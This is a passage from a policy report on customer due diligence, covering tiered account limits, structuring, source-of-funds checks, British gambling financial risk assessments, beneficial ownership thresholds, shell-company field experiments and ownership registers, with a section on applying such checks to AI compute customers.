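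India's rules also limit a small account to 12 months, which the bank can extend by another 12 only if the holder shows that she has applied for an official identity document. M-Pesa, which lets people store and send money by phone, has no tier that people can use without an identity document. Its caps instead limit what anyone can do with a stolen phone or a borrowed identity.

Binance's first tier had a withdrawal cap too high to be a meaningful limit. In July 2021, a person who had given only an email address could withdraw two bitcoin a day, then worth more than $70,000. The exchange cut the limit sharply that month and began requiring identity checks from all users in August. In November 2023 it pleaded guilty in the United States to failing to maintain an effective anti-money-laundering programme and agreed to pay more than $4.3 billion.

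Light checks seem to bring in customers. South African banks launched a basic account called Mzansi in 2004, helped by an exemption that let them skip proof of home address for accounts with low limits. Customers had opened more than six million by the end of 2008, but roughly four in ten were inactive, and a bank learns nothing from an inactive account that would help it move the customer to a higher tier. The accounts were also cheap and heavily advertised, so we cannot tell from this figure how much of the growth came from dropping the address requirement.

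Whether customers move up also depends on whether they can get the missing document. India did much to solve this by giving more than a billion people a biometric identity number, Aadhaar, which reduces the need for accounts that require no official document. Nigeria has moved in the same direction. In December 2023 its central bank ordered banks to obtain a bank verification number or a national identity number for every personal account, including those in tier 1, and to block withdrawals from accounts without one.

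Evidence of abuse is harder to interpret. In November 2016 India abruptly withdrew its largest banknotes, and people had to deposit their old notes or lose them. Balances in the basic accounts that the government had promoted to poor households rose by about 270 billion rupees, or 60%, in two weeks. Officials suspected that wealthier people were passing undeclared cash through other people's accounts, and the central bank restricted withdrawals. But poor households had to deposit their own savings at the same time, and the totals don't show how much of the increase came from each source. Not all of these accounts had light checks, either. Still, the episode suggests that a large stock of little-used accounts can quickly become useful to people other than their owners.

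### Two customers who split their deposits

A bank might, for example, raise a customer's deposit limit as they provide more information. First-tier customers give a name, a birth date and a phone number, and can deposit up to $300 per calendar month. Second-tier customers have also shown a valid identity document and can deposit up to $3,000. Third-tier customers have also explained their income and have no fixed limit, but staff review unusual totals.

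Daniel has a first-tier account and $2,400 in cash, which he plans to deposit at $100 a day for 24 days. No single deposit looks odd, and a limit on the size of each deposit would let all 24 through. The monthly cap stops him because it applies to their total. He reaches the $300 cap on the third day, and the bank refuses the fourth deposit until he shows an identity document.

Daniel can still pay in $300 on 31 March and another $300 on 1 April, because the cap resets each calendar month. A cap on any 30 consecutive days would block the second deposit. He could then pay in $300 every month, or $3,600 over a year, but the bank may well accept that for a small account. A bank that does not could add an annual cap, as India's rules do.

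Elena also has $2,400. She opens eight first-tier accounts at the same bank and pays $300 into each on one afternoon. Every account is within the monthly cap, so the rule that stopped Daniel doesn't stop her. The bank needs a cap on the total across all of a person's accounts. It can apply that cap only if it can tell that the eight accounts are hers, and at the first tier it has only the details she typed in. An identity number that the bank has verified would link the accounts, which is one reason for Nigeria to want a number from even the poorest bank customers.

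If Elena asks seven friends to open accounts in their own names, the cap per person also fails. The remaining clue is where the money goes. If eight new accounts each receive $300 and send it to the same recipient within a day, that is worth asking about. The EU regulation has a concept for this, linked transactions, which it defines as two or more transactions with the same or similar origin, destination and purpose, or other relevant characteristics, over a specific period. According to Springlex's copy of the draft criteria, firms must identify linked transactions so that customers cannot get round the thresholds for one-off transactions, and transactions may be linked even if they meet none of the listed criteria. That leaves room for judgement but creates some uncertainty for the firm. If the friends used eight different banks, no bank acting alone could add up the total, and supervisors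 would need to combine records.

The cap and the difficulty of getting an account together deter laundering. If Elena could buy an account in somebody else's name for $30, and the bank closed it after a month, she would pay 10% of the money she moved at a cap of $300, but only 1% at a cap of $3,000. To deter her equally at the higher cap, the second tier's document check would have to make such an account ten times as expensive. A bank that raises its caps for commercial reasons without strengthening its checks makes laundering cheaper.

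### Customers who stop just short

People respond to thresholds. Splitting up cash transactions to avoid the $10,000 cash report, known as structuring, is still among the most common reasons that US banks give in their suspicious activity reports. According to his 2015 indictment, Dennis Hastert, a former Speaker of the US House of Representatives, made 15 cash withdrawals of $50,000 until his bank asked about them in 2012. He then withdrew about $952,000 in at least 106 visits, taking less than $10,000 each time and roughly $9,000 on average. He pleaded guilty to structuring.

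His case can support either side. He knew from the threshold exactly how much he could withdraw without a report, and he used that knowledge for more than two years. But avoiding reports also led him to make more than a hundred similar transactions, a far more distinctive pattern than the original 15. He could have legally withdrawn larger sums, and the bank would only have had to file a form.

A single conviction cannot show how common the behaviour is, so economists look for bunching, an excess of transactions just under a threshold compared with a smooth curve fitted to the rest of the data. If the curve predicts 1,000 deposits between $9,500 and $10,000 and the bank counts 1,400, customers probably adjusted about 400 of them. The count cannot show which ones, or why. Suspicion reports are a poor substitute because banks program their software to look for deposits near the limit and so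 find many of them.

Many of those people may be honest. A shop's insurance might cover only $10,000 of cash on the premises, so the owner goes to the bank whenever the till gets close. Others dislike paperwork or fear that a report will attract the tax authorities. In 2017 the US Treasury's inspector general for tax administration reviewed a sample of IRS structuring investigations and found that the money was legal in about nine out of ten cases where its origin could be determined. Structuring is a crime in the United States even when the money is legal, and agents had seized funds from small businesses on that basis. In 2019 Congress limited such seizures to money that came from an illegal source or was used to conceal another crime.

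Bunching works better as a reason to ask a question than as proof of guilt. A shopkeeper whose insurance policy explains the pattern can answer quickly.

### Why use tiers at all

The case for tiers assumes that customers differ in risk and that a firm can partly see the difference in advance. The first assumption is undisputed, but the second is weaker because the visible signs are crude. A country of origin or a cash-based trade is some evidence about a group but very little about any one member. Political office is a better sign because it gives a person the opportunity to commit a specific crime, but it also covers many honest officials and their relatives.

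Checks also burden honest customers. Using the strictest checks for everyone would shut out many people who fail remote proofing or have no documents, and would leave staff less time for difficult cases. This seems to be the strongest part of the argument.

The argument also depends on limits containing the harm that a badly checked customer can do. A cap of $300 a month contains almost any harm from one account, but 100 such accounts can together take in $30,000 a month. The cap's effectiveness therefore depends on how hard it is to obtain another account, and the low tiers are weakest here because they require the least proof of identity. Caps work best where a person can hold only one account, or where each extra account costs a launderer a substantial share of the money it can move.

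Finally, firms must notice when a customer outgrows a tier. Fixed caps make this easy, as they did with Daniel. Changes in behaviour are harder to spot, and a bank with a poor understanding of normal activity will miss them.

Published thresholds show evaders where to stop, as critics object, but keeping them secret would not help much, because customers can discover a limit by running into it and honest people need to know which documents to bring. A firm can publish its caps but keep its monitoring rules private. An evader then knows that the limit is $300 but not how many similar accounts sending money to the same place will trigger a review. Evasion is still possible, but it takes more accounts and more helpers, any of whom might expose the scheme.

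The other objection is that firms often respond to a high-risk tier by dropping everyone in it, a practice known as de-risking. Suppose a small money-transfer business's account earns a bank $500 a year, while enhanced checks cost $2,000. Even if 99 in 100 such businesses are honest, the bank loses $1,500 a year on each, before counting the chance of a fine. It has a good reason to close all 100 accounts, and more accurate information about any one business wouldn't change that unless it made the checks cheaper.

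In 2018 the US Government Accountability Office estimated that about 80% of banks along the south-western border had limited or refused accounts for customers they considered high-risk, because such customers attract heavier oversight. Some of those refusals were probably right, but the survey does not show how many. In 2013 Barclays decided to close the accounts of a large number of money-transfer firms in Britain, including Dahabshiil, which carried remittances to Somalia, a country with hardly any formal banks. Families who lose a regulated way to send money may turn to cash couriers, whom no bank monitors.

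Legal rules can push in the same direction. Under the regulation on EUR-Lex, AMLA may issue a recommendation about a foreign bank with serious weaknesses, after consulting that bank's own supervisor and allowing two months for a reply. EU banks that hold accounts for it must then end the relationship unless they conclude the safeguards on both sides are adequate. A cautious compliance officer can justify ending the relationship far more easily than keeping it. FATF tells supervisors to give firms credit for the risks they have reduced, which makes it somewhat safer to keep such a customer but doesn't lower the $2,000 cost of the checks. Shared identity checks might lower that cost, and fees that reflect it might offset it, though a small remittance firm may not be able to pay them.

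## Asking where the money comes from

A bank that has put a customer in a high-risk tier, or noticed a payment that doesn't fit, will usually ask about money next. Staff may ask three separate questions in one email, and customers often mistake them for one.

Source of funds is the origin of the particular money in a transaction. For the woman who wired $400,000 for a house, it was the sale of a flat. Source of wealth is the origin of a customer's total assets, in her case perhaps 20 years of salary and a gift from her parents that helped her buy the flat. Affordability is whether a customer can spend a sum without serious financial harm. Firms ask about funds and wealth to find the proceeds of crime, and about affordability to protect the customer.

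Someone can pass a check on affordability, source of funds or source of wealth and fail another. A burglar who bets £500 a week and has no debts can afford his gambling, although the money is stolen. A widow who spends her husband's life insurance on online slots has a legal source of funds but may soon have nothing left. A minister can show the contract for the villa he sold, which explains where the funds came from but not how he bought a villa on a minister's salary. This is why enhanced due diligence on politicians covers the source of their wealth as well as their funds.

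### From the request to the answer

Some triggers for asking are automatic, such as the customer holding political office. Most depend on the firm's judgement, such as a payment far above the customer's usual level, a job that doesn't account for the amounts, or money from an unrelated third party. The firm then asks for documents that would support the customer's explanation.

| Claimed origin | Usual documents | What they leave open |
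|---|---|---|
| Salary | Payslips, bank statements | Whether the customer could have saved that much |
| Sale of a house | Contract, and a statement showing the money arrive | How the seller came to own it |
| Inheritance | Court papers, or a letter from the lawyer handling the estate | Where the dead person's money came from |
| Business profits | Accounts, tax returns, dividend records | Whether the sales took place |
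| Gift or loan | Signed agreement, and the giver's own bank statement | Where the giver got it |

Staff mostly use arithmetic to test whether a customer's explanation is plausible. Suppose a consultant says he saved €400,000 in ten years on take-home pay of €45,000 a year. He earned €450,000 in that time, so he would have had to live on €5,000 a year. That might be true if his wife paid all the bills, and staff can ask for her payslips. Without such an explanation, his claim is implausible even if his own payslips are genuine. Staff also check the customer's explanation against records the customer doesn't control, such as land registers and company filings. Some firms use open banking, which lets a customer authorise the firm to read account data directly from the bank. This data is much harder to forge than a PDF statement.

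As the right-hand column shows, every source of money has an earlier source, so no firm can trace it back indefinitely. In practice, a firm stops when the remaining doubt seems small given the sum and the customer.

A customer may fail to answer because the money is criminal, because he finds the question insulting, or because he threw the contract away years ago. The firm often cannot tell which. It can turn away a new customer, but money already in the account is harder to deal with, because paying out criminal proceeds may be an offence. A British firm can ask the National Crime Agency for consent and wait up to seven working days for an answer. If the agency refuses, the firm must hold the money for another 31 days, which a court can extend. Because the request is secret, an honest customer whose account is frozen is not told why.

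Gambling operators also have a financial reason to ask too late. Because deposits earn them money and withdrawals cost them money, an operator might accept £10,000 and ask about its origin only when the customer wins. British licence rules therefore forbid operators from requiring information as a condition of withdrawal if they could reasonably have asked for it earlier, unless another law requires it at that point.

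### Two kinds of check on British gamblers

Gambling operators in Great Britain check for both crime and harm, often using the same team. For harm, the Gambling Commission, the regulator, has one light check in force and is preparing a deeper one.

The light check starts when a customer's net deposits (deposits minus withdrawals) pass £150 in any 30 days. The Gambling Commission lowered the threshold to £150 in February 2025. It had been £500, according to LBC's *High-spending online gamblers to face financial risk assessments*. The operator searches public records for signs of financial difficulty, such as bankruptcy, but does not see the customer's credit file.

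The deeper check, a financial risk assessment, does use credit files. The operator sends the customer's details to a credit reference agency, a company that records how people repay loans and bills so that lenders can judge them. According to a July blog post by Helen Rhodes, who runs the project at the Commission, the agency sends back an overall rating and indicates whether the customer has defaults, multiple arrears, significant arrears or a debt management plan (Rhodes (2026), in *Financial risk assessments update*). A debt management plan is an arrangement to pay off creditors gradually. The agency does not lower the customer's credit score, and the operator may not use the data commercially.

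The thresholds fall in stages, according to the Gambling Commission's *Commission to introduce Financial Risk Assessments in staged approach* (2026). The Netherlands introduced its own thresholds in October 2024.

| Rule | Trigger for most adults | Trigger for younger adults | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, light check | £150 net in 30 days | Same | Search of public records |
| Britain, assessment, stage 1 | Over £5,000 net in 24 hours | Over £2,500 net in 24 hours | Credit reference data, largest operators only |
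| Britain, assessment, final stage | Over £1,000 net in 24 hours or £3,000 in 90 days | Over £750 net in 24 hours or £2,000 in 90 days | Credit reference data |
| Netherlands, contact | Monthly deposit limit above €350 | Above €150 | Operator must speak with the player about the risks |
| Netherlands, affordability | Over €700 net a month | Over €300 net a month | Operator must establish that the player can afford it |

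In Britain "younger" means under 25, and the lower stage 1 figure also covers other high-risk groups. The Dutch line is 24.

Many British newspapers and bettors call the assessments affordability checks. Rhodes (2026), in *Financial risk assessments pilot*, rejects the name because nobody looks at the customer's income and the thresholds do not cap spending. She is right by the ordinary meaning of "affordability". The Dutch €700 rule is an affordability check, since an operator can hardly apply it without evidence of income. The British check finds people who have already fallen behind on their debts, so it can miss people who are about to, such as a man who is gambling away his savings and will have no arrears until they run out.

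Each operator counts only the deposits it receives. Someone who deposits £2,900 at each of four sites over 90 days, a total of £11,600, triggers no assessment even at the final stage. Detecting this would require pooled records, as it would for friends who spread cash over eight banks.

### What the pilot measured

The Gambling Commission promised in its *Consultation response* not to introduce the assessments until it was satisfied that the data-sharing could work well. It began a pilot in September 2024 with a group of the largest online operators. The operators sent credit reference agencies details of accounts that had previously crossed high-spending thresholds, and the agencies returned the assessment each account would have received at the time. No customer was affected, because the operators did not act on the results.

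The first stage of the pilot used inactive accounts. The Gambling Commission counted more than 530,000 assessments of about 300,000 accounts, and about 95% were "frictionless", meaning that the agency could assess the customer without asking them for anything. The second stage covered active customers, with about 1.7 million assessments of some 860,000 accounts. *Financial risk assessments pilot* (Rhodes, 2025) reports that the frictionless share rose to 97%, ranging from 95.5% to 98.6% across the three agencies. More recent data may explain the improvement. The government had expected 80% of assessments to be frictionless.

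The Commission expects fewer than 3% of accounts to need an assessment at the final thresholds. If 3% of those fail to match, roughly one in 1,000 accounts would need another method such as open banking or documents. The government's estimate had implied six in 1,000.

Some failures began with the original identity check. Operators had let customers register with an initial instead of a first name, or with a business address, so the agency could not find them. People who had recently moved to Britain or changed their name also failed to match, and customers under 25 failed more often than older ones. About 3% of assessments found a "thin file", a person whom the agency could identify but knew little about. The Commission counts these as frictionless and as showing no financial risk. That is reasonable if the aim is to find existing debts, but a thin file is weak evidence that someone is doing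 well financially.

Two of the agencies also compared the high spenders with their wider populations. Depending on the operator, the high spenders were two to five times as likely to have had a default in the previous year, and two to four times as likely to have a debt management plan. This supports looking at these customers in particular. But if two in 100 people in the comparison group had a recent default, four to ten in 100 high spenders would, and the great majority would not.

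The weakest area was consistency between the agencies, which gave operators different results without enough information to understand why. The agencies collect data from different sectors and use their own rating systems. Rhodes argues that when they disagree, the most likely reason is that one has underestimated the customer's difficulties, and that operators' current methods are even less consistent. Rhodes may be right, but whether an operator spots a customer's debts can still depend on which agency it hired.

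### The decision as it stands in late 2026

The Commission's board postponed its decision in the spring and later approved the staged introduction, which the Commission announced on 7 July 2026. In the early stages, operators will not face enforcement for failing to act on a result, but all their existing duties still apply. *UKGC Sets Up Two Groups For Financial Risk Checks* (2026) reports that the Commission had set up a delivery group and a credit information group by 17 November. The Commission planned to confirm the stage 1 timetable at the end of the year, according to *Gambling Commission Forms Financial Risk Check Groups* (Tupikova, 2026), so no operator was yet running the assessments on live customers in mid-November 2026.

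The decision came out before the full evidence. Gardner (2026), in *Letter from the Acting Chief Executive of the Gambling Commission regarding Implementation*, told a parliamentary committee in July that the Commission would publish the full dataset and methods in the autumn, with commercially sensitive parts aggregated. James Noyes, who sat on a panel advising on the evaluation of the gambling reforms, had already resigned because the checks might start before any independent evaluation. Barber, in *Government washes its hands of responsibility as uncertainty over affordability checks continues*, reports that Tim Miller, an executive director at the Commission, has argued that nobody can properly evaluate a policy before introducing it. Both have a point, because a pilot in which nobody acts on the results can measure how many people match but cannot show how customers respond when an operator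 cuts off their bonuses.

### What operators failed to ask

In August 2022 Entain, the owner of Ladbrokes and Coral, agreed to pay £17 million after a Commission investigation. One online customer had deposited £742,000 in 14 months without adequate checks on the source of the money. Another had deposited £186,000 in six months, and the company did not ask where the money came from even though it knew the customer lived in social housing.

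QuinnBet, a smaller online operator, obtained payslips from one customer showing about £2,000 a month, and he then deposited and lost £9,000 in four days. The Racing Post's *QuinnBet to pay £609,000 settlement to the Gambling Commission over regulatory failures* reports that other customers deposited significant funds with no evidence of a legitimate source, and that the company failed to run the light check on everyone who met the threshold.

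The payslips were evidence of a legal income, but £9,000 was four and a half months' pay. He might have had savings, a loan or stolen money, and each would have called for a different response. An operator that files a payslip without checking it against the customer's spending has collected sensitive data for no benefit. The new assessment might not have helped either, because the agency would have reported no financial difficulty if he had never missed a payment.

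### Intrusion and the illegal market

Bettors object that a bookmaker has no business knowing about their debts, since gambling is legal and people can buy a car without such a check. Rhodes says credit data is used only at high levels of spending because it is sensitive. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, said in 2023 that the law does not prevent the checks, provided that firms share data transparently and proportionately. The Gambling Commission explains that the credit industry then approved a limited exemption from its own rules so that gambling firms could receive the data. The checks can therefore be lawful, but whether they are proportionate depends on how many people they help, which nobody has measured.

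Operators say the checks won't be frictionless in practice and thousands of people will have to send in financial documents to keep betting. The racing industry, which depends on betting income, fears losing £250 million over five years, according to the Racing Post's *BHA 'disappointed' that Gambling Commission has not recognised its concerns over affordability checks*. The Commission replies that the assessments should replace many of operators' current document requests. This is plausible for customers whose assessments raise no concerns, but for the others it depends on the operator. A cautious compliance team may well demand bank statements or close the account, just as banks drop whole groups of risky customers, though the Commission says it wants neither outcome.

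The more serious objection is that customers will move to unlicensed sites that don't check them at all. A study for the international federation of racing authorities found 19.4 visits to illegal sites for every 100 to licensed ones in the first seven months of 2026. Hristov, in *BHA Acknowledges Regulatory Efforts, But Warns That Illegal Gambling Is Still on the Rise*, reports this as roughly one visit in five, though 19.4 out of 119.4 is closer to one in six. For a smaller set of 32 unlicensed sites, the ratio rose from about 1 per 100 in late 2021 to 6.8 per 100.

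Growth on that scale is hard to dismiss, even when the body reporting it has an interest in the answer. But the financial risk assessments cannot have caused it, because no operator was running them. Operators' own requests for documents may have contributed, as may the rise in duty on online casino games to 40% in 2026. Visits are also a poor guide to how much people stake, and the industry's figures for stakes are weaker. The Betting and Gaming Council, the operators' trade body, estimated illegal bets on the winter jump-racing season at £500 million, but Tupikova (2026) points out in *BGC Black Market Jump Racing Estimate Comes Without a Method* that its release did not say how it reached the figure.

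The Netherlands is a better test because operators there have applied real affordability thresholds since 2024. The Dutch regulator reported in 2025 that average losses per account had fallen after the rules took effect. It also estimated that around nine in ten players used licensed sites, but that only about half of the money spent on online gambling went to them. This would be expected if the heaviest spenders, whom the rules are meant to protect, were leaving licensed sites. However, the Dutch gambling tax also rose in January 2025, so the effects of the tax and the thresholds are hard to separate.

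### The lottery winner and the car wash

A warehouse worker wins £2 million on the national lottery and deposits £20,000 with a casino. His source of funds and source of wealth are easy to establish, because the lottery company can confirm that it paid him and his bank statement shows the payment. A rule that compared his spending with his salary would stop him, although he can afford the loss. The British assessment ignores his salary, but it could flag him for a debt he has since repaid, because defaults stay on a British credit file for six years. To judge a case like this, operators need more detail on how recent and severe a customer's difficulties are, and they have asked the Commission for it.

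A car wash owner who takes cash writes the documents that explain her money herself, and her tax return shows only what she declared. Her bank therefore has to estimate the most the business could physically take. If she has two bays, washes a car in ten minutes and opens ten hours a day, she can wash 120 cars. At £10 each, she can take at most £1,200 a day, so daily deposits of £2,000 need an explanation. Water bills, wages and the share of customers who pay by card narrow the range further. These checks limit how much criminal money could pass through the business, but they would not detect deposits of £900 a day when it really takes £600.

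### A start-up with an opaque investor

A new company with no revenue wants to rent 1,000 AI chips for 100 days. At an assumed price of $2.50 per chip-hour, the 2.4 million chip-hours cost $6 million. The money comes from an offshore fund that does not disclose its investors. The compute provider wonders whether they are the people who will really be using the chips. Tracing the payment would answer that only if all of the following were true:

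1. The provider can see whose account the payment comes from.
2. It can follow the money back from that account to the people who supplied it.
3. Whoever supplied the money decides what the chips do.
4. The provider learns this before the job is finished.

The provider can usually see the paying account, since it needs to collect its money. When a customer buys through a reseller, the provider sees the reseller's account instead. Free credits, which start-ups often receive, leave no payment to trace.

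Tracing the money further back is much harder. The start-up's bank knows that the money came from the fund, and the fund's bank may know who invested, but neither will tell a cloud provider, which has to rely on documents from the customer, as a bank does with the car wash. The fund may also invest through shell companies, which have no real business of their own. And if the start-up has raised money from six investors, the dollars mix in one account and nobody can say whose $6 million paid for the chips.

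The third premise is the weakest. Most investors do not choose what a company computes, and a pension fund with 2% of the shares may never have heard of the job. Someone can also direct the work without paying for it. The founder may take instructions from a former employer, or a government may put pressure on an engineer's family. If a foreign laboratory rents chips under its own name with its own revenue, the provider learns nothing new by tracing the money.

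A source-of-wealth inquiry into a fund can easily take several weeks. That leaves time to stop a 100-day computing run, but a five-day run would finish before the inquiry unless the provider holds the order until it has an answer.

Asking is still reasonable. A front company has no income, so someone has to fund it, and larger computing orders require more money. The same order for 10,000 chips would cost $60 million, and far fewer people can supply that quietly. The plausibility test also carries over well and requires no tracing. A company that has announced $2 million of investment and orders $6 million of computing should be able to say who is paying the difference. It may have an honest answer, such as a funding round that closes next month, but the question is a small burden and most established customers would never face it. To find out who directs the job, the provider would do better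 to ask who can give the engineers instructions and who will receive the trained model, and to use the source of the money to check the answers.

No prominent compute rule or proposal seems to require a source-of-funds check. The January 2021 White House order on cloud customers, and the rule that the US Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 to implement it, would have providers record a foreign customer's means and source of payment, such as a card number, a bank or a cryptocurrency wallet address. These records would identify the paying account but not where its money came from. They could still help an investigator, who can use legal powers to make the bank disclose the rest. The one warning sign about money in US export guidance is a customer who offers cash for a very expensive item that buyers would normally finance. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers borrow finance's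 most intensive checks for the largest customers. This could extend to source of funds, because banks include it in those checks, but Heim and colleagues emphasize who owns the company.

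## Finding who controls a corporate customer

Most large buyers of computing power are companies, so checking the passport of the employee who opens the account reveals little about who controls the customer. The employee may soon change jobs, and someone she has never met may decide how the company uses the chips. The provider has to identify the people who control the company, as banks have had to do with their corporate customers for years.

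A search for who controls a corporate customer can end at the beneficial owner, who is always a person, or at the ultimate parent, the company at the top of the customer's chain of ownership. A subsidiary of a large listed group has an obvious ultimate parent but often no meaningful beneficial owner, because thousands of funds and individuals each own a small share of the group. US chip export rules use the ultimate parent because they mainly concern which country a buyer belongs to, whereas a bank looking for a drug trafficker needs to identify the beneficial owner.

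### Why a 24% share can be enough

Money-laundering rules set an ownership threshold, usually 25%, so that firms do not have to identify every small shareholder. As the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) explains in *FinCEN Proposes Changes To Customer Due Diligence Requirements For Financial Institutions*, US banks must identify everyone who directly or indirectly owns 25% or more of a corporate customer, plus one person with "significant responsibility to control, manage, or direct" it. At most four people can own 25% each, so a bank has to identify no more than five people.

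Suppose Anna owns 60% of company B, and B owns 40% of company C, which wants to open an account. Her indirect share of C is 0.60 × 0.40, or 24%. That is below the 25% threshold, so a bank that looked only at ownership would not record her. If she also held 2% of C directly, her total would be 26% and the bank would have to record her.

The 24% is a fair measure of what Anna earns from C but a poor measure of her power over it. When C pays out €100, B receives €40, and €24 of that is hers. But with 60% of B, she decides how B votes its entire 40% of C. If 30 investors hold 2% of C each and half of them vote at the annual meeting, B has 40 of every 70 votes cast and wins any ordinary decision. B might also have a contract that lets it appoint most of C's directors, in which case Anna would control C even if every investor voted. She could also control C without owning any shares, if her cousin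 held them and did as she asked.

Anna will count as a beneficial owner under the EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation once it applies. The regulation normally multiplies shares along the chain, as above. But it treats anyone with more than half of a company as controlling it, and a person who controls B counts as a beneficial owner of C if B itself holds at least 25% of C. Firms must also look for control by other means, such as voting agreements, family ties and the right to appoint directors, whatever the shareholdings are. US banks record only the one extra name, usually that of the chief executive, who may be someone Anna appointed and can dismiss.

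Five partners who each own 20% would also fall below a 25% threshold. A 10% threshold would include them, but the bank could then have to verify up to ten owners per company, nearly all of them harmless.

### Researchers posing as customers

These rules depend on firms asking the right questions. The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested whether firms do so in 2010 and 2011 by posing as customers. They sent more than 7,000 emails to about 3,800 company-formation firms, which set up companies for clients and should, under the FATF standards, identify the people behind those companies. As they describe in *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies*, they wrote as 21 invented consultants who each wanted a company and stressed confidentiality. Most of the consultants also asked which identity documents they would need.

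*Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) compares these results with a second round in 2020 and 2021, which used a larger pool of firms and about 5,400 emails. The published shares do not add up to exactly 100%.

| Response to the email | 2010–11 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| Refusal | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Offer, with certified identity documents required | 9.7% | 5.6% |
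| Offer, with uncertified documents required | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| Offer, with no identity documents required | 8.7% | 10% |

In the first round, 22% of the firms that replied asked for no identification, and 48% asked either for none or for uncertified documents. Those replies include refusals, and among firms willing to do business, three in ten asked for no identification. The second-round results were no better and perhaps slightly worse, although governments had tightened their rules in the meantime. Findley and colleagues are cautious about the comparison because some firms had closed, others had opened, and the researchers had searched for firms more thoroughly in the second round.

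Anonymous companies were harder to get in tax havens than in rich countries. On average, a customer had to write to more than 25 firms in tax havens before one offered a company without asking for identification, compared with about ten in the OECD, a club of mostly wealthy democracies. In the United States, 78% of emails went unanswered, but 274 of the 660 replies offered an anonymous company. Rich countries had pressed the havens to reform, but apparently put less pressure on their own firms.

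A country's official grades are a weak guide to what its firms do. *Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017) compared the firms' answers with the grades that FATF evaluators had given each country. The grade for rules on beneficial ownership explained less than 4% of the variation in what firms did, and the grades for two related rules on customer checks explained almost none.

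The researchers also randomly varied the emails to see whether firms took more care with riskier customers. The baseline customer came from a wealthy country with little corruption. Another came from a corrupt country and worked in government procurement. A third had a nationality associated with terrorism and said he worked for an Islamic charity in Saudi Arabia. These are the results for firms outside the United States.

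| Customer | No reply | Certified documents required | No documents required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 44.9% | 18.9% | 8.7% |
| Corruption risk | 53.6% | 15.2% | 8.9% |
| Terrorism risk | 58.1% | 15.3% | 5.4% |

More firms ignored the risky customers, but those that replied hardly checked them more closely. Among firms that replied, 34% required certified documents from the baseline customer, 33% from the corruption risk and 37% from the terrorism risk. Ignoring a risky customer protects only that firm, because the customer can write to another. An offer to pay extra for confidentiality reduced the share of firms that required certified documents to 14%. *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2014) reports that quoting international law made no significant difference overall, though Allred and colleagues found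 that firms in tax havens did respond to it.

After studying company-formation firms, the researchers registered a dozen real shell companies around the world and sent over 15,000 requests for accounts to 5,000 banks, according to *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021), by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists. Some companies came from places associated with corruption, terrorism or tax evasion, and others from Australia and New Zealand. Their stated yearly revenue was $500,000, $3 million or $30 million. Signs of terrorism risk made banks less likely to reply and more likely to refuse. Companies from tax havens got about as many replies as others, and banks were less likely to follow the identification rules with them. About a third of the document requests from banks and intermediaries did not specify that the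 documents had to be the beneficial owner's, so any representative's passport would apparently have been accepted.

Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024), in *Banking bad?*, conclude that the risk-based rules do not work in practice. The summary published with their data is milder, describing banks as "moderately responsive to risk", with small effects. Promised revenue had no effect, so greed does not explain the results well, and the researchers suspect that banks were following routines. The experiment measured first replies to emails, not opened accounts, and some of these banks would presumably have asked for more information before accepting any money. It is therefore better evidence of how banks screen initial inquiries than of how many anonymous companies get accounts.

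### What the registers hold

The United States has never had a complete register where a firm could look up a company's owners instead of asking the customer. *Beneficial Ownership Information Access and Safeguards* (Federal Register, December 2023) described investigators as mostly limited to commercial databases and information banks had collected. The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 was meant to fill this gap by making most companies report their owners to FinCEN, and reporting began in January 2024. In March 2025 FinCEN exempted companies formed in the United States, so the requirement now covers only foreign companies registered to do business there. The bank's file is again the main official record of who owns an American start-up, and a compute provider cannot see it.

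FinCEN has also changed how often banks must collect the information. Until this year they had to identify and verify a company's owners each time it opened another account, so a chain with an account for each of its 40 shops might have submitted the same names 40 times. An order of 13 February 2026, announced in FinCEN's *Information on Complying with the Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Final Rule*, ended that. Banks now have to do it in three situations:

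- when the customer opens its first account;
- when the bank learns something that casts reasonable doubt on the information it holds;
- when the bank's own risk-based procedures call for it.

On 17 November 2026 FinCEN proposed to write this relief into the regulation. The proposal would also let banks obtain ownership data from third parties, provided the customer certifies it. More controversially, banks could no longer identify beneficial owners by the taxpayer numbers that the government gives to people without a Social Security number, and the rule would expressly allow banks to ask about an owner's immigration status where the risk justifies it. Comments are due by 19 January 2027, and a final rule would take effect 90 days after publication. The proposal is separate from the wider revision that the Corporate Transparency Act requires, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring in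 *FinCEN Proposes Changes to the Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Rule* (2026). FinCEN was due to propose that revision by January 2025, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026).

WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) supports the change in frequency, arguing that collecting the same facts again has little value and annoys customers. That is right when nothing has changed, but opening a new account also gave the bank a fixed occasion to discover a change of owner. If Anna buys a company between its first account and its second, the bank may not learn of the sale until the next periodic review, whose timing depends on how risky the bank thought the company was under its old owner.

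Both the old rule and the proposed one have a larger weakness. Banks must verify that a named owner is who he claims to be, but they don't have to establish that he owns the company, so they may correctly identify someone who isn't the owner. They may take the customer's word on ownership unless they have reason to doubt it, as the National Law Review's *FinCEN’s Proposed CDD Rule* explains.

EU countries have registers of beneficial owners, which a 2015 directive required and a 2018 directive opened to the public. In November 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down general public access as an excessive intrusion on owners' privacy. Under a 2024 directive, authorities and regulated firms such as banks can search the registers, and so can people with a legitimate interest, including journalists and campaign groups that investigate financial crime. Member states had until July 2026 to write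 these access rules into national law. A business about to deal with a company can also claim a legitimate interest if it wants to avoid a link to money laundering. A compute provider might qualify that way, although money laundering would seldom be its main concern.

The EU registers will be only as reliable as the checks on what companies enter. Britain's register long accepted entries without proof, and Findley and colleagues found an owner listed as Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven". The 2024 directive requires the bodies that run EU registers to verify entries and lets them inspect companies. Banks must also report differences between the register and their own files. These reports can expose a false entry if the bank got the owner's name from another source, but if the company gave the same false name to both the bank and the register, the records will match.

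### When the verified customer is an honest go-between

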